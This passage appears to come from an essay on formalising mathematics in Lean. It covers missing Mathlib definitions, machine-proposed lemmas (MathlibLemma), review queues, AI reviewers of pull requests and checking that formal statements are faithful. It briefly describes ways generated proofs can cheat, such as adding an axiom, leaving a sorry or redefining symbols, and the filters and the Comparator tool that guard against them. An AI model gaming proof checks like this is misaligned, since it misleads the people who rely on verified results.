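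A mistake in one of those new definitions could make a proof fail, but it couldn't change the theorem, because the experts had already fixed the statement. A mistake in a definition used in the statement would change the theorem without any warning from Lean, but the experts had written all of those definitions and other people had checked them. Arnal and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that machines can fill in missing proofs, but weaker evidence that they can fill in missing definitions.

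Peter Scholze's 2020 challenge to formally check a technical theorem about Ext groups shows how much work definitions can add. The Lean library did not then have Ext groups, which are algebraic objects. As Buzzard recalled in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the paper took fewer than ten lines to reduce the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. The community formalised the proof of that statement, about eight pages long, in six months, but formalising the reduction took more than a year.

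Some definitions also depend on theorems. Geometers use a space called *M*(*g*, *n*), whose points represent curves with *g* holes and *n* marked points. In the same discussion, Buzzard pointed out that even proving this space exists is far from trivial. People could first specify the properties the space should have, and an AI system could then try to complete the definition by proving that such a space exists.

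### The Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Such a shape has cohomology groups, which record information about its holes in each dimension. It also contains smaller shapes defined by polynomials, and the cycle class map assigns each of these an element of a cohomology group. The conjecture says that certain elements, called Hodge classes, are all combinations, with rational coefficients, of the elements assigned to smaller shapes.

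An expert can state this conjecture in a sentence or two. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks the cycle class map and other definitions used in the statement. None of this code goes towards proving the conjecture. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, takes two lines to state, although its formal proof runs to millions of lines.

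Results that mathematicians proved long ago can have the same problem. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the groups that are the building blocks of finite groups. Most belong to infinite families, but 26, called the sporadic groups, do not. Mathlib lacks definitions of most sporadic groups. A statement of the classification in Tau Ceti depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

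Buzzard wrote in *Accelerating mathematics*, early in 2026, that Mathlib was missing "literally hundreds" of the definitions that modern mathematicians use. One is the automorphic representation, a central object in the Langlands program, which is a large web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Mathlib would need other definitions first, including that of a reductive group. Even Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem needs many definitions from the 1980s or earlier that were missing from Lean. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* lists what the project needs and describes some items as probably multi-year research projects.

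In August 2025 Weiyi Wang suggested making a list of "1000+ definitions" from Wikipedia, to match the list of theorems. Buzzard replied in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that his project on recent theorems would inevitably produce such a list, but that it might not come close to 1,000. Even a few hundred missing definitions matter, because a theorem that mentions one of them can't be formalized until that definition is.

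Benchmarks for AI systems can hide this gap. Most problems in Lean's *Problems*, a collection for testing provers, can be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well a system would do in subjects whose basic objects Lean doesn't have.

### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures in May 2025 as an open collection of statements for people and AI systems to prove. It is mainly meant to test whether machines can discover proofs, and unsolved conjectures are useful for this because a model can't have memorised the answer. Mathematicians can also submit a problem once and have many AI systems attempt it.

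*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the project, counts 7,559 statements:

| Kind of statement | Number | With a known formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Open research problems | 1,642 | None |
| Solved research problems | 2,923 | 1,234 (42%) |
| Textbook problems | 242 | 158 (65%) |
| Tests of definitions | 2,144 | 2,109 (98%) |
| Basic facts about new definitions | 608 | 598 (98%) |

Some of the 7,559 statements are about the same problem. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the Hadamard conjecture is that one exists of size 4*k* for every positive whole number *k*. The collection can include separate statements for the general conjecture, the known cases up to *k* = 166, and the first open case, *k* = 167.

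The second row of the table gives another measure of what is missing. Mathematicians have settled all 2,923 statements with informal proofs, and Lean has the definitions needed to state them, but 1,689 have no recorded formal proof.

Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* asks contributors to tag each entry by subject and to give references and a precise statement in ordinary language. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every submission, though most of the recent ones use AI tools. Open problems have `sorry` in place of a proof. Solved problems can include a short proof, usually of no more than 25 to 50 lines. Contributors put longer proofs elsewhere and link to them.

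The project also encourages contributors to test new definitions by proving simple facts about them. An early definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of *xⁱ* to be odd for every *i*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every *i*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Anyone who tried to prove that 1 + *x* satisfied it would have found the mistake.

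The conjectures have exposed many gaps in Mathlib. Contributors have written 251 files of supporting material that it lacks, and they keep these in a separate directory so that new conjectures don't have to wait for Mathlib's review and next monthly release. The files define standard ideas, some of them fairly elementary, including Latin squares, Turing machines, many graph invariants and the density of a set of whole numbers. The project gradually submits the material to Mathlib, but some of it may be too specialised.

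The statements are spread very unevenly across subjects. Contributors have tagged 4,689 as number theory and 2,372 as combinatorics, but only 180 as algebraic geometry, the subject of the Hodge conjecture. The imbalance comes partly from the sources. The Erdős catalogue supplied 3,424 statements, the encyclopedia of integer sequences 1,800, and *Written on the Wall II*, a list of conjectures by a successor to Graffiti, 171. The paper also attributes the imbalance to Mathlib's coverage. Erdős problems are nearly always easy to state, even when they are very hard to solve, so a collection dominated by them will tend to make the shortage of definitions look smaller than it is.

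### The Annals Challenge

In Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, published in August 2026, Buzzard's team announced Lean statements of 50 theorems from papers that had appeared since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading research journal. They cover about 20% of the journal's papers from that period, which implies a total of roughly 250 papers. The theorems already have published proofs, which an AI system can try to formalise.

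According to the funder's description, Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, the project should eventually contain hundreds of statements from top journals. Progress was slow at first. In December, Buzzard said in Zulip Chat Archive's *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements* (2025) that publishing only ten statements would be "a bit ridiculous" and that collecting enough might take another year. To write 50 statements, the team created many new definitions and got them accepted into Mathlib.

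Buzzard challenged other people to state more of the journal's theorems, but expected it to be very hard to get near 100%. A paper's main theorem might mention automorphic representations, or the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, an elaborate algebraic structure attached to a kind of space that first arose in mechanics. The team probably also began with the easiest theorems to state, so the remaining 80% will likely need more new definitions per paper.

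This is the most informative measure of Mathlib's coverage of current research, because experts chose the papers for their importance, not for how easy they were to formalise. But it covers only one journal, and it counts statements, which does not show whether Mathlib has the lemmas needed to prove them.

### Folklore lemmas

Even with the right definitions and a complete published proof, a formaliser can get stuck because the library lacks a folklore lemma. In *MathlibLemma*, a project to generate such lemmas by machine, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite Terence Tao's experience with a Lean project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose elements have few distinct pairwise sums. Tao found the mathematically interesting parts comparatively easy to formalise, while the "technical obvious steps" took the longest, especially those about independent random variables.

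A typical fact of this kind is that if *X*, *Y* and *Z* are independent, then *X* + *Y* is independent of *Z*. A formal proof might combine *X* and *Y* into a pair, show that the pair is independent of *Z*, and then show that adding the two members of the pair preserves independence. If the library already has this fact as a lemma, the proof takes one line.

Nobody can count the missing folklore lemmas by searching papers, because many of them are not in any paper. As indirect evidence, Arnal and colleagues report that about 93% of GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions used auxiliary lemmas, though some of these are probably useful for only one theorem and so are not folklore.

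The same result suggests that missing folklore is less of an obstacle than it was for Tao in 2023, at least for a strong AI system, which can prove many of these lemmas as it needs them. But proving them separately in each project duplicates work, and readers have to get through several versions of the same fact.

### What to translate and what to propose

Most missing theorems have published statements and proofs, which autoformalisation can turn into Lean if the definitions exist. But the published text may be incomplete. Buzzard notes that some papers assume results that are "known to the experts", and he expects formalisation to reveal exactly what these assumptions are. If nobody has written such a result down, the translator has to work out what it says.

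Definitions usually exist in print too, but a word-for-word translation may not be good enough for a library. SLMath, a mathematics institute with a 2027 programme on formal definitions, wants them to be correct, easy to use and suitably general. Textbooks, for example, often define the limit of a sequence and the limit of a function separately, while Mathlib uses a single, more abstract definition for both. Choosing such a definition takes judgement about what later users will need, but it doesn't require a program that makes conjectures.

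Of the known mathematics missing from formal libraries, automated conjecturing could help most with folklore. Some folklore is in textbook exercises and lecture notes, where a program could find and translate it. Other facts are rarely or never written down because ordinary notation hides them. Lean treats the whole number 5 and the real number 5 as different objects, so its library needs a lemma saying that adding two whole numbers and converting the sum to a real number gives the same result as converting each number first and then adding. Textbooks that construct the number systems may state this, but most mathematical writing uses it without stating it.

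New definitions create a similar need. Once a library defines the density of a set of whole numbers, users will expect it to include the facts that the even numbers have density 1/2 and that a set never has a smaller density than one of its subsets. A program such as QuickSpec, which looks for laws connecting a given list of functions, is a natural way to find facts like the second.

But a program needs to propose lemmas only if people want them in the library before a proof needs them. Researchers could identify useful lemmas by comparing the supporting lemmas in many separate formal proofs. If several unrelated projects each had to prove the same lemma, it probably belongs in Mathlib.

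## Can machine-proposed lemmas get into Mathlib?

MathlibLemma, which cites Tao's trouble with "technical obvious steps", is probably the most direct test so far of whether a program can supply missing folklore. Liu and colleagues had language models propose thousands of small facts that Mathlib seemed to lack, and the models proved about 1,500 of them. The researchers then cleaned up six and submitted them to Mathlib, whose maintainers accepted three.

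### How MathlibLemma works

Like LeanConjecturer, MathlibLemma gives a model an existing Mathlib file, but it asks for missing facts instead of variations on the theorems already there. The work goes through four modules, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. The discovery module reads the whole file and writes new lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Its instructions suggest guessing from the names of existing lemmas, making analogues of them, and thinking about how the file's topic interacts with others.
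2. The judge module decides whether each statement is mathematically true, ignoring mistakes in the Lean code.
3. The formalizer module corrects the code until Lean accepts the statement. It has up to ten tries, with Lean's error messages to help, and must not attempt a proof.
4. The prover module plans and writes a proof. If Lean rejects it, the model can make two rounds of corrections.

Judging the mathematics before correcting the code keeps a good idea from being rejected over a misspelt name. At the end, a simple program rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or adds an axiom, since a model could otherwise "prove" a lemma by assuming it.

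### From 9,148 proposals to 1,506 proofs

Liu and colleagues ran the first three modules on 109 Mathlib files, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked for at least 100 lemmas per file and got an average of 84. They removed the statements that aesop could prove and gave the rest to seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5.1 separately. Only two of the seven were trained specifically to write Lean proofs.

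| Stage | Statements left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 9,148 | |
| Judged to be true | 6,150 | 2,998 |
| Accepted by Lean | 4,317 | 1,833 |
| Not proved by aesop | 4,028 | 289 |
| Proved by at least one model | 1,506 | 2,522 |

The judge rejected more statements than any other step before the proofs. The researchers checked 53 of the rejected statements and found that 46% were valid. If that sample is typical, the judge rejected almost 1,400 valid statements, nearly as many as the whole system eventually proved.

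Many of the unproved statements were also true. Experts using Mathlib, search tools and AI proved 107 of the 138 they tried, or 78%. In a separate check on five files, they proved 79 of 94. Liu and colleagues estimate from the larger check that about 86% of the 4,028 statements are provable, although the models proved only 37%.

The provers were handicapped because they couldn't search Mathlib and had to supply lemma names from memory. GPT-5.1 often cited lemmas that don't exist. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had trained on Mathlib, rarely did, but it performed badly in abstract subjects such as category theory. No single model proved more than about 19% of the statements, so the total of 37% depended on combining models with different weaknesses.

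Of the 31 statements that the experts could not prove, 25 lacked a hypothesis or left out a necessary connection between the objects. Five were false for other reasons, and one would have needed a lot of extra theory. A missing hypothesis can make a lemma false. For example, the integral of *f* + *g* is the integral of *f* plus the integral of *g*, provided that both integrals exist. A textbook can leave that condition unstated because readers will assume it, but in Lean the lemma is false without it, because Mathlib gives the value 0 to an integral that doesn't exist. If *f*(*x*) = 1/*x* and *g*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x* for *x* between 0 and 1, neither function has an integral, so the two values in Mathlib add up to 0. But *f* + *g* is always 1, so its integral is 1.

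Liu and colleagues asked the model to list the necessary hypotheses before writing each lemma, but this made almost no difference. With either set of instructions, 123 of 160 statements compiled. Reviewers found 117 of the 123 written under the new instructions provable, and left seven of the 123 written under the old ones unresolved. Each group contained two clear cases of a missing hypothesis.

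These checks are good evidence that most of the statements are true, but much weaker evidence that Mathlib lacks them. The formalizer rejects a lemma if its name is already taken, but an existing fact under a new name can pass. LeanConjecturer's `exact?` test removed 62% of the statements that Lean had accepted. LeanConjecturer prompted its model for near-copies, so that percentage was probably unusually high, but some of MathlibLemma's 4,028 statements are likely to be duplicates too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restatements of Mathlib results may remain.

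The whole run cost about $700 in fees for AI models, with $200 spent on producing the statements and $500 on proving them. That is 46 cents per proved lemma, not counting the cost of running some of the models locally or any of the human work of preparing and reviewing a submission. At $50 an hour, 46 cents pays for about half a minute of that work.

### Six submissions

People propose changes to Mathlib through pull requests, which others can discuss before a maintainer merges them. Liu and colleagues chose six of their proved lemmas, from analysis, measure theory and probability, and cleaned up the names and proofs by hand. Maintainers merged three and rejected one because Mathlib already covered it. The researchers did not pursue the other two further before publishing their paper.

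One of the merged lemmas is about central moments. The central moment of order *p* of a random quantity *X* is the average value of (*X* − *m*)ᵖ, where *m* is the average of *X*. When *p* is 2, this is the variance. Without the declarations of the variables' types, the lemma says:

```
theorem centralMoment_congr_ae (h : X =ᵐ[μ] Y) :
    centralMoment X p μ = centralMoment Y p μ
```

The hypothesis `h` is that *X* and *Y* are equal except on an event of probability zero. The conclusion is that they have the same central moments. For example, let *X* be a random number between 0 and 1, and let *Y* be the same number, except that *Y* is 100 if *X* is exactly 1/2. The probability of getting exactly 1/2 is zero, so changing the value there doesn't affect the variance.

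The three-line proof first shows that *X* and *Y* have the same average, *m*. Then (*X* − *m*)ᵖ and (*Y* − *m*)ᵖ agree except on an event of probability zero, so their averages agree too. The result is too simple for a probability textbook to call a theorem, but the lemma saves anyone replacing *X* by *Y* in a formal proof from unfolding the definition and repeating the argument.

The other two merged lemmas are equally modest. One is that the Grönwall bound, a standard tool for bounding solutions of differential equations, never decreases with time if its parameters are not negative. The other is about kernels, which assign a measure to each input. If a kernel assigns the same measure to every input, restricting the kernel to a set gives the same result as restricting the measure first and then forming the kernel.

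The pilot shows that a program can find at least a few facts that Mathlib lacked and its maintainers wanted, but it can't show what share of the 1,506 proved lemmas they would accept. The researchers chose and edited the six lemmas, and presumably avoided ones that looked unpromising. Even in a random sample of six, three acceptances would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. One of the six also turned out to be redundant, which is a little worrying given that they were hand-picked.

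The models in this experiment date from 2025, and provers have since become much stronger, as GPT-6 Astra's results on AutoformBench show. A current model would probably prove most of the true statements that these models failed to prove. That would mean several thousand proved lemmas instead of 1,506, and someone would still have to decide which belong in Mathlib.

### What reviewers ask for

A pull request to Mathlib must first pass automatic tests, which check that everything compiles and that there is no `sorry`. People then review it. The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists the main things to consider, roughly from easiest to hardest: style, documentation, location, improvements, and how well the new material fits into the library.

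Suppose someone submits a correct proof that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² for all real numbers. A reviewer would reject it because Mathlib already has a more general version that also covers complex numbers and polynomials. If Mathlib didn't have the identity, the reviewer would still ask for the general version, because otherwise someone would soon need the same fact for polynomials and the library would end up with several copies. Finding the right level of generality means noticing that the identity needs *ab* = *ba*, so the general version leaves out matrices.

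The lemma's location matters because a file can use only what it imports. If the general identity were in a file about real numbers, someone working on polynomials would have to import the real numbers to get it. The name matters because people who know Mathlib's naming conventions can often find a lemma by guessing its name. In `centralMoment_congr_ae`, the first part names the quantity, `congr` indicates that replacing one object by an equivalent one doesn't change the result, and `ae` stands for "almost everywhere".

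Reviewers also check whether a proof will survive changes elsewhere in the library. For example, the tactic `simp` simplifies an expression using lemmas that people have tagged for it. An author can instead list exactly which lemmas `simp` should use, which may run faster but breaks if anyone renames one of them. SkillsMP's *mathlib-review*, a set of instructions for AI agents reviewing Mathlib code, therefore recommends plain `simp` unless measurements show that it is too slow.

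Another of these rules applies in systems whose smallest element is 0, such as the natural numbers, where "*x* is not 0" and "*x* is greater than 0" are equivalent. The instructions recommend the first form for a hypothesis, because it is easier to check, and the second for a conclusion, because it is more useful to whoever applies the lemma. A generated lemma could be true and still use the wrong form in both places.

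Mathlib also doesn't aim to contain everything. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* says that single lemmas in existing theories and longer extensions of those theories are almost always welcome. For a new theory, contributors should ask whether mathematics departments normally teach or study the material and whether the maintainers are interested in it. If not, a separate project that imports Mathlib may be a better place for it. Folklore lemmas like the three from MathlibLemma are therefore the easiest machine-written material to fit into the library, at least one at a time.

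### The rules on AI-written code

Mathlib does not ban AI tools. In its guide, the Lean community asks contributors to name any tool they used and explain how they used it, partly because machines make different mistakes from people and reviewers need to know which kind to look for. Contributors must also understand all the code and be able to vouch for it. The community warns that a submission may have negative value if they can't, because they are leaving the real work to others.

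According to the guide, AI-written code as of March 2026 fails to meet Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and meeting them requires people to understand and write Lean by hand. The guide states that people who want to help without learning to do this should not submit anything, because the maintainers would spend more effort on the submission than it was worth.

One discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive illustrates some of the faults behind that judgement with a hypothetical AI formalisation of a well-documented piece of theory. The AI might produce a complete proof of the main theorem, but one ten times as long as an expert's, with needless definitions that have no supporting lemmas and small lemmas that should just be steps in a larger proof. MathlibLemma's merged results avoid most of these faults, but they are very short and people had edited them.

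Larger pieces of code can be much harder to rescue. After Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing, the project's original team tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case. Avigad and colleagues report that the team found it better to discard the code and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. The values that Avigad and colleagues propose for formal libraries include setting standards and keeping to them. According to Alonso's (2026) summary in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, accepting bad code with a plan to fix it later is counterproductive.

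Disclosure of AI use is difficult to enforce. In a January 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant worried that people would easily forget to mention AI in a submission. Pietro Monticone described recording which proofs a person had written and which came from the AI system Aristotle. Chris Henson liked naming the AI as a co-author of each change, which some tools can do automatically.

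Experience elsewhere in open-source software gives some reason for concern. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined submissions that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Most added new material, few were merged, and contributors disclosed using AI in only 14% of them. Careful contributors may disclose it much more often, since the sample contains only submissions that a maintainer objected to. Some maintainers gave no reason for the label except that the code looked like AI output, so people may have written a few of the submissions themselves.

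### How long is the queue?

Mathlib's review backlog is smaller than its total number of open pull requests. There were about 1,000 open in August 2024, according to Lean Zulip's *Number of open PRs* (2024), but Michael Rothgang estimated that only about 200 were ready for review. Another 150 or so were waiting for other pull requests. By September 2025 the total had almost doubled, to just under 2,000.

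The Mathlib Initiative, a programme that supports the library's development, calls the review queue the "primary constraint" on Mathlib's growth. Its *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 reports about 300 submissions waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. A submission can go through several rounds of review, and three rounds at two weeks each would take six weeks, plus the author's time to make changes between them.

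Only maintainers can give final approval. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers in early 2025, and there were also 28 in August 2026. Experienced reviewers who are not maintainers can approve a submission first, which makes the final check quicker. They did this for about a third of the merged pull requests Rothgang counted (1,659 of 4,986).

The Mathlib Initiative planned to hire research mathematicians as an editorial team to sort submissions, do initial reviews and find suitable experts. It also planned better software for managing the queue, including a way to close abandoned submissions. It wanted contributors to get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

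MathlibLemma could overwhelm even a much faster review system. Submitting each of its 1,506 proved lemmas separately would make a queue of 300 six times as long. If an average review took 20 minutes, checking them all would take about 500 hours, while generating them cost $700. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against bulk submission.

Besides the queue, the work of submitting lemmas is an obstacle. Liu and colleagues had 1,506 proofs but prepared only six submissions, and they didn't see two of those through. Even if Mathlib's reviewers had unlimited time, somebody would still have to find the duplicates, generalise and rename the lemmas, and respond to comments. Submitters currently do much of that work, and moving it to the reviewers would only make the queue longer.

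### Can a language model judge what is ready?

An obvious response is to use AI for the reviewing too. In *MathlibPR* (2026), Xie, Liu and Zhang, who all also worked on MathlibLemma, tested how well AI could do this. They collected 15,895 compiling versions of past Mathlib submissions. Maintainers merged 11,409 of them. The other 4,486 were earlier versions that were later revised, or final versions of submissions that were never merged.

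The systems had to tell the two kinds apart. Each received the code changes, the surrounding file and a summary of Mathlib's guidelines. Later rounds added automatic warnings about style and imports, and then the submission's title and description. The systems could not see the reviewers' comments, which would have revealed the answer. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, could also inspect the rest of the library.

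These are the results with all the information supplied. Answers that are "uncertain", late or in the wrong format count as wrong. The last row shows the score for a program that always answers "ready".

| System | Ready versions identified | Unready versions identified | Average | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 56.2% |
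| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| Always "ready" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The agents' figures come from a balanced set of 1,000 versions, and the others from the full collection. Codex did barely better than the program that always approves, because it approved nearly everything. Claude Code scored low partly because many of its answers timed out or had formatting errors.

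The agents also scored each version for readiness, however, and these scores were better than chance. Codex scored a ready version higher than an unready one about 61% of the time, and Claude Code about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Codex called a version unready about 83 times in 1,000, and was right about 60 of those times. Its objections could therefore be worth a reviewer's attention, but its approval is very weak evidence that a version is ready.

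Xie and colleagues also compared earlier and final versions of the same submission, so that differences between subjects couldn't affect the result. DeepSeek gave the final version the higher score 51% of the time, counting ties as half. There were too few pairs to test the agents this way.

The test may be harder than real reviewing. An author might have changed an early version to correct a typo, or because another part of Mathlib had changed, and nobody could reliably guess that from the code. Some submissions went unmerged only because their authors lost interest, although excluding all unmerged submissions changed the results by less than a percentage point. The researchers did not ask human experts to do the same task, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The agents' models are also no longer among the strongest. Still, these results do not support letting a model of that generation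 merge code by itself.

Xie and colleagues suggest using such systems to flag likely problems and help decide what to review first, with people making the final decision. They point out that reviewing helps contributors learn and the community reach agreement, which an automatic verdict would not do. Their data might be more useful for training the models that write lemmas, since each pair contains a version that compiled and the improved version that Mathlib accepted.

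### What could be automated first?

A program can answer some of the questions that reviewers ask. It can search for an existing theorem that immediately proves the new one, as LeanConjecturer does. To test whether a lemma is too narrow, it can remove a hypothesis, or replace the real numbers with a more general system, and see whether a proof still compiles. It can also find which files already import everything the lemma needs. Running these checks before submission would save reviewers time without requiring a model to judge the lemma's value.

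Code quality is harder to calculate. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman suggests a score that combines the library's length, the number of style warnings, the lengths of individual proofs and the time Lean takes to compile them. Changes that lowered the score could then go in automatically. This might work for rewriting existing proofs, but any new lemma makes the library longer, so the rule would tend to reject useful additions. It would also reward deleting lemmas that nobody had used yet. thequantummilkman expects that the "optimal" library by this score would look strange and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula.

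Others would avoid Mathlib's queue by putting AI-written material elsewhere. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a library called "merely true", which would merge anything that passed automatic checks, while Tau Ceti and the number-theory library AINTLIB use AI reviewers. These arrangements protect the maintainers' time, but people who import only Mathlib cannot use a lemma in a separate library.

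Reviewers are often willing to consider AI-written code if somebody takes responsibility for it. Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing software in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. They did not automatically reject AI-written submissions, but they wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, the reviewers had to do the work themselves.

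The clearest reason to accept a proposed lemma would be a list of existing proofs that it shortens. MathlibLemma can't supply one, because its discovery module reads a single file and doesn't look for proofs that got stuck. According to SkillsMP, when a proof has to force two expressions to match by unfolding their definitions, the library is usually missing a basic lemma about them. A program could search Mathlib for such proofs, propose the missing lemma and use it to simplify them. The reviewer would then be judging a lemma that already has several uses, instead of guessing whether anyone will need it.

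## How can a reader tell that a formal statement means what it should?

Anyone who cites a theorem from a formal library relies on the statement meaning what its name and description suggest. Fidelity is the agreement between a formal statement and the informal statement it is supposed to express. The kernel can't test fidelity because it works only on the formal statement and its proof.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

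The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Kevin Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena is easy to mistake for the real one. With the condition on *n* moved to the front, it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A reader who knows the theorem will probably supply the word "positive" without noticing that it is missing. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, so the statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Excluding that case isn't enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so both *a* and *b* have to be positive. The statement that Anthropic's system proved also requires *c* to be positive, which is unnecessary but harmless.

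Somebody would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author meant to add the condition `0 < a` but typed `a < 0`, the theorem would apply to no numbers, because no natural number is less than 0, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives examples of both kinds, using the informal theorem that every continuous function *f* on a compact set *K*, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, has a maximum.

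| Formal version | Status |
|---|---|
| If *K* is not empty, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | True, and what the theorem means |
| The same, without requiring that *K* is not empty | False, because an empty set contains no *x* |
| For every *y* in *K*, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Trivially true, since *x* can be *y* |

The last version has the same symbols as the correct one, but in a different order. It holds even for functions that have no maximum, yet someone could add it to a library under the real theorem's name and cite it for years.

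### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard suggests asking four questions about a Lean repository before believing that it confirms a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

If a formal statement matches the paper's statement, a proof of it would be about the right theorem. In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, but by Buzzard's count the code for about 38 of them (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard got the impression that OpenAI published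 the collection before some of the formalisations were complete. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

Other mismatches are smaller. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point to a theorem from another paper in the release. The theorem requires a two-dimensional complex (a space built from triangles), but the Lean version omits the dimension requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes.

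Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's AI system proved in Lean, takes only a few lines to state, but the file containing those lines imports more than 250,000 lines of the Tau Ceti library. About 5,600 of these define the groups in the classification. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the strongest evidence that those definitions are right.

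A proof that a list of groups is complete is fairly good evidence against some mistakes in the list's definitions. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing, and the completeness claim would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against extra entries, because adding a group to a complete list leaves it complete. A statement without a proof, such as the proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, has no support of this kind.

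Compiling the code shows that Lean accepts it, but this can be hard for an outsider. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and he declined to endorse the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim a formal proof, says that the build must include the file with the main theorem. Otherwise the repository can compile without Lean checking that theorem.

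Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author could write `axiom shortcut : FermatsLastTheorem` and then cite `shortcut` as the proof. Listing the axioms reveals this, as it reveals a `sorry`. A more devious author could redefine the symbol `^` so that a statement that appeared to be about powers was about something easier. Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, guards against such tricks. The user puts the intended theorem in one file and the proposed solution in another, and lists the axioms that the solution may use. Lean's manual recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. But someone still has to write the intended theorem correctly. If both files contained the faulty definition with `a < 0`, Comparator would find no difference between them.

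### How reliable is Lean?

In October 2026, Hales asked how far mathematicians can rely on Lean, a broader question that includes the one about kernel bugs. He begins with the logic because he values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability.

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that careless rules for forming sets lead to a contradiction. The set of all sets that aren't members of themselves would have to both be and not be a member of itself. Set theory avoids the problem by restricting which sets exist. Type theory, which Lean uses, avoids it by making the expression that causes it a syntax error. Hales reassures mathematicians used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate between set theory and a type theory like Lean's. Translating the type theory into set theory requires extra axioms about inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes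 so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

For statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's type theory proves exactly what set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves. Anyone who accepts that version of set theory therefore has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic for these statements.

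The program that applies the logic, called the kernel, can still contain mistakes. Lean's developers fixed one such mistake in the summer of 2026, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels. A single command rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that the kernel's rules can't lead to a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent.

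Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about the value of extra checkers. He notes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness faults, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught one that the original kernel had missed. Extra checkers should still make a false proof harder to construct, because it would have to get past all of them. They can't help with a mistranslated theorem, because they would all correctly accept its proof.

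### A correct theorem with unfamiliar steps

The final statement of the Fermat formalisation is short enough for most mathematicians to check. Its intermediate results are harder to check, and they are the ones that would be useful to reuse in a library. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared some of them with the papers they came from. For each selected part of a paper, one AI agent matched the statements with the Lean code and reported any differences. A second agent checked the report against the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for Lean declarations that the first had missed.

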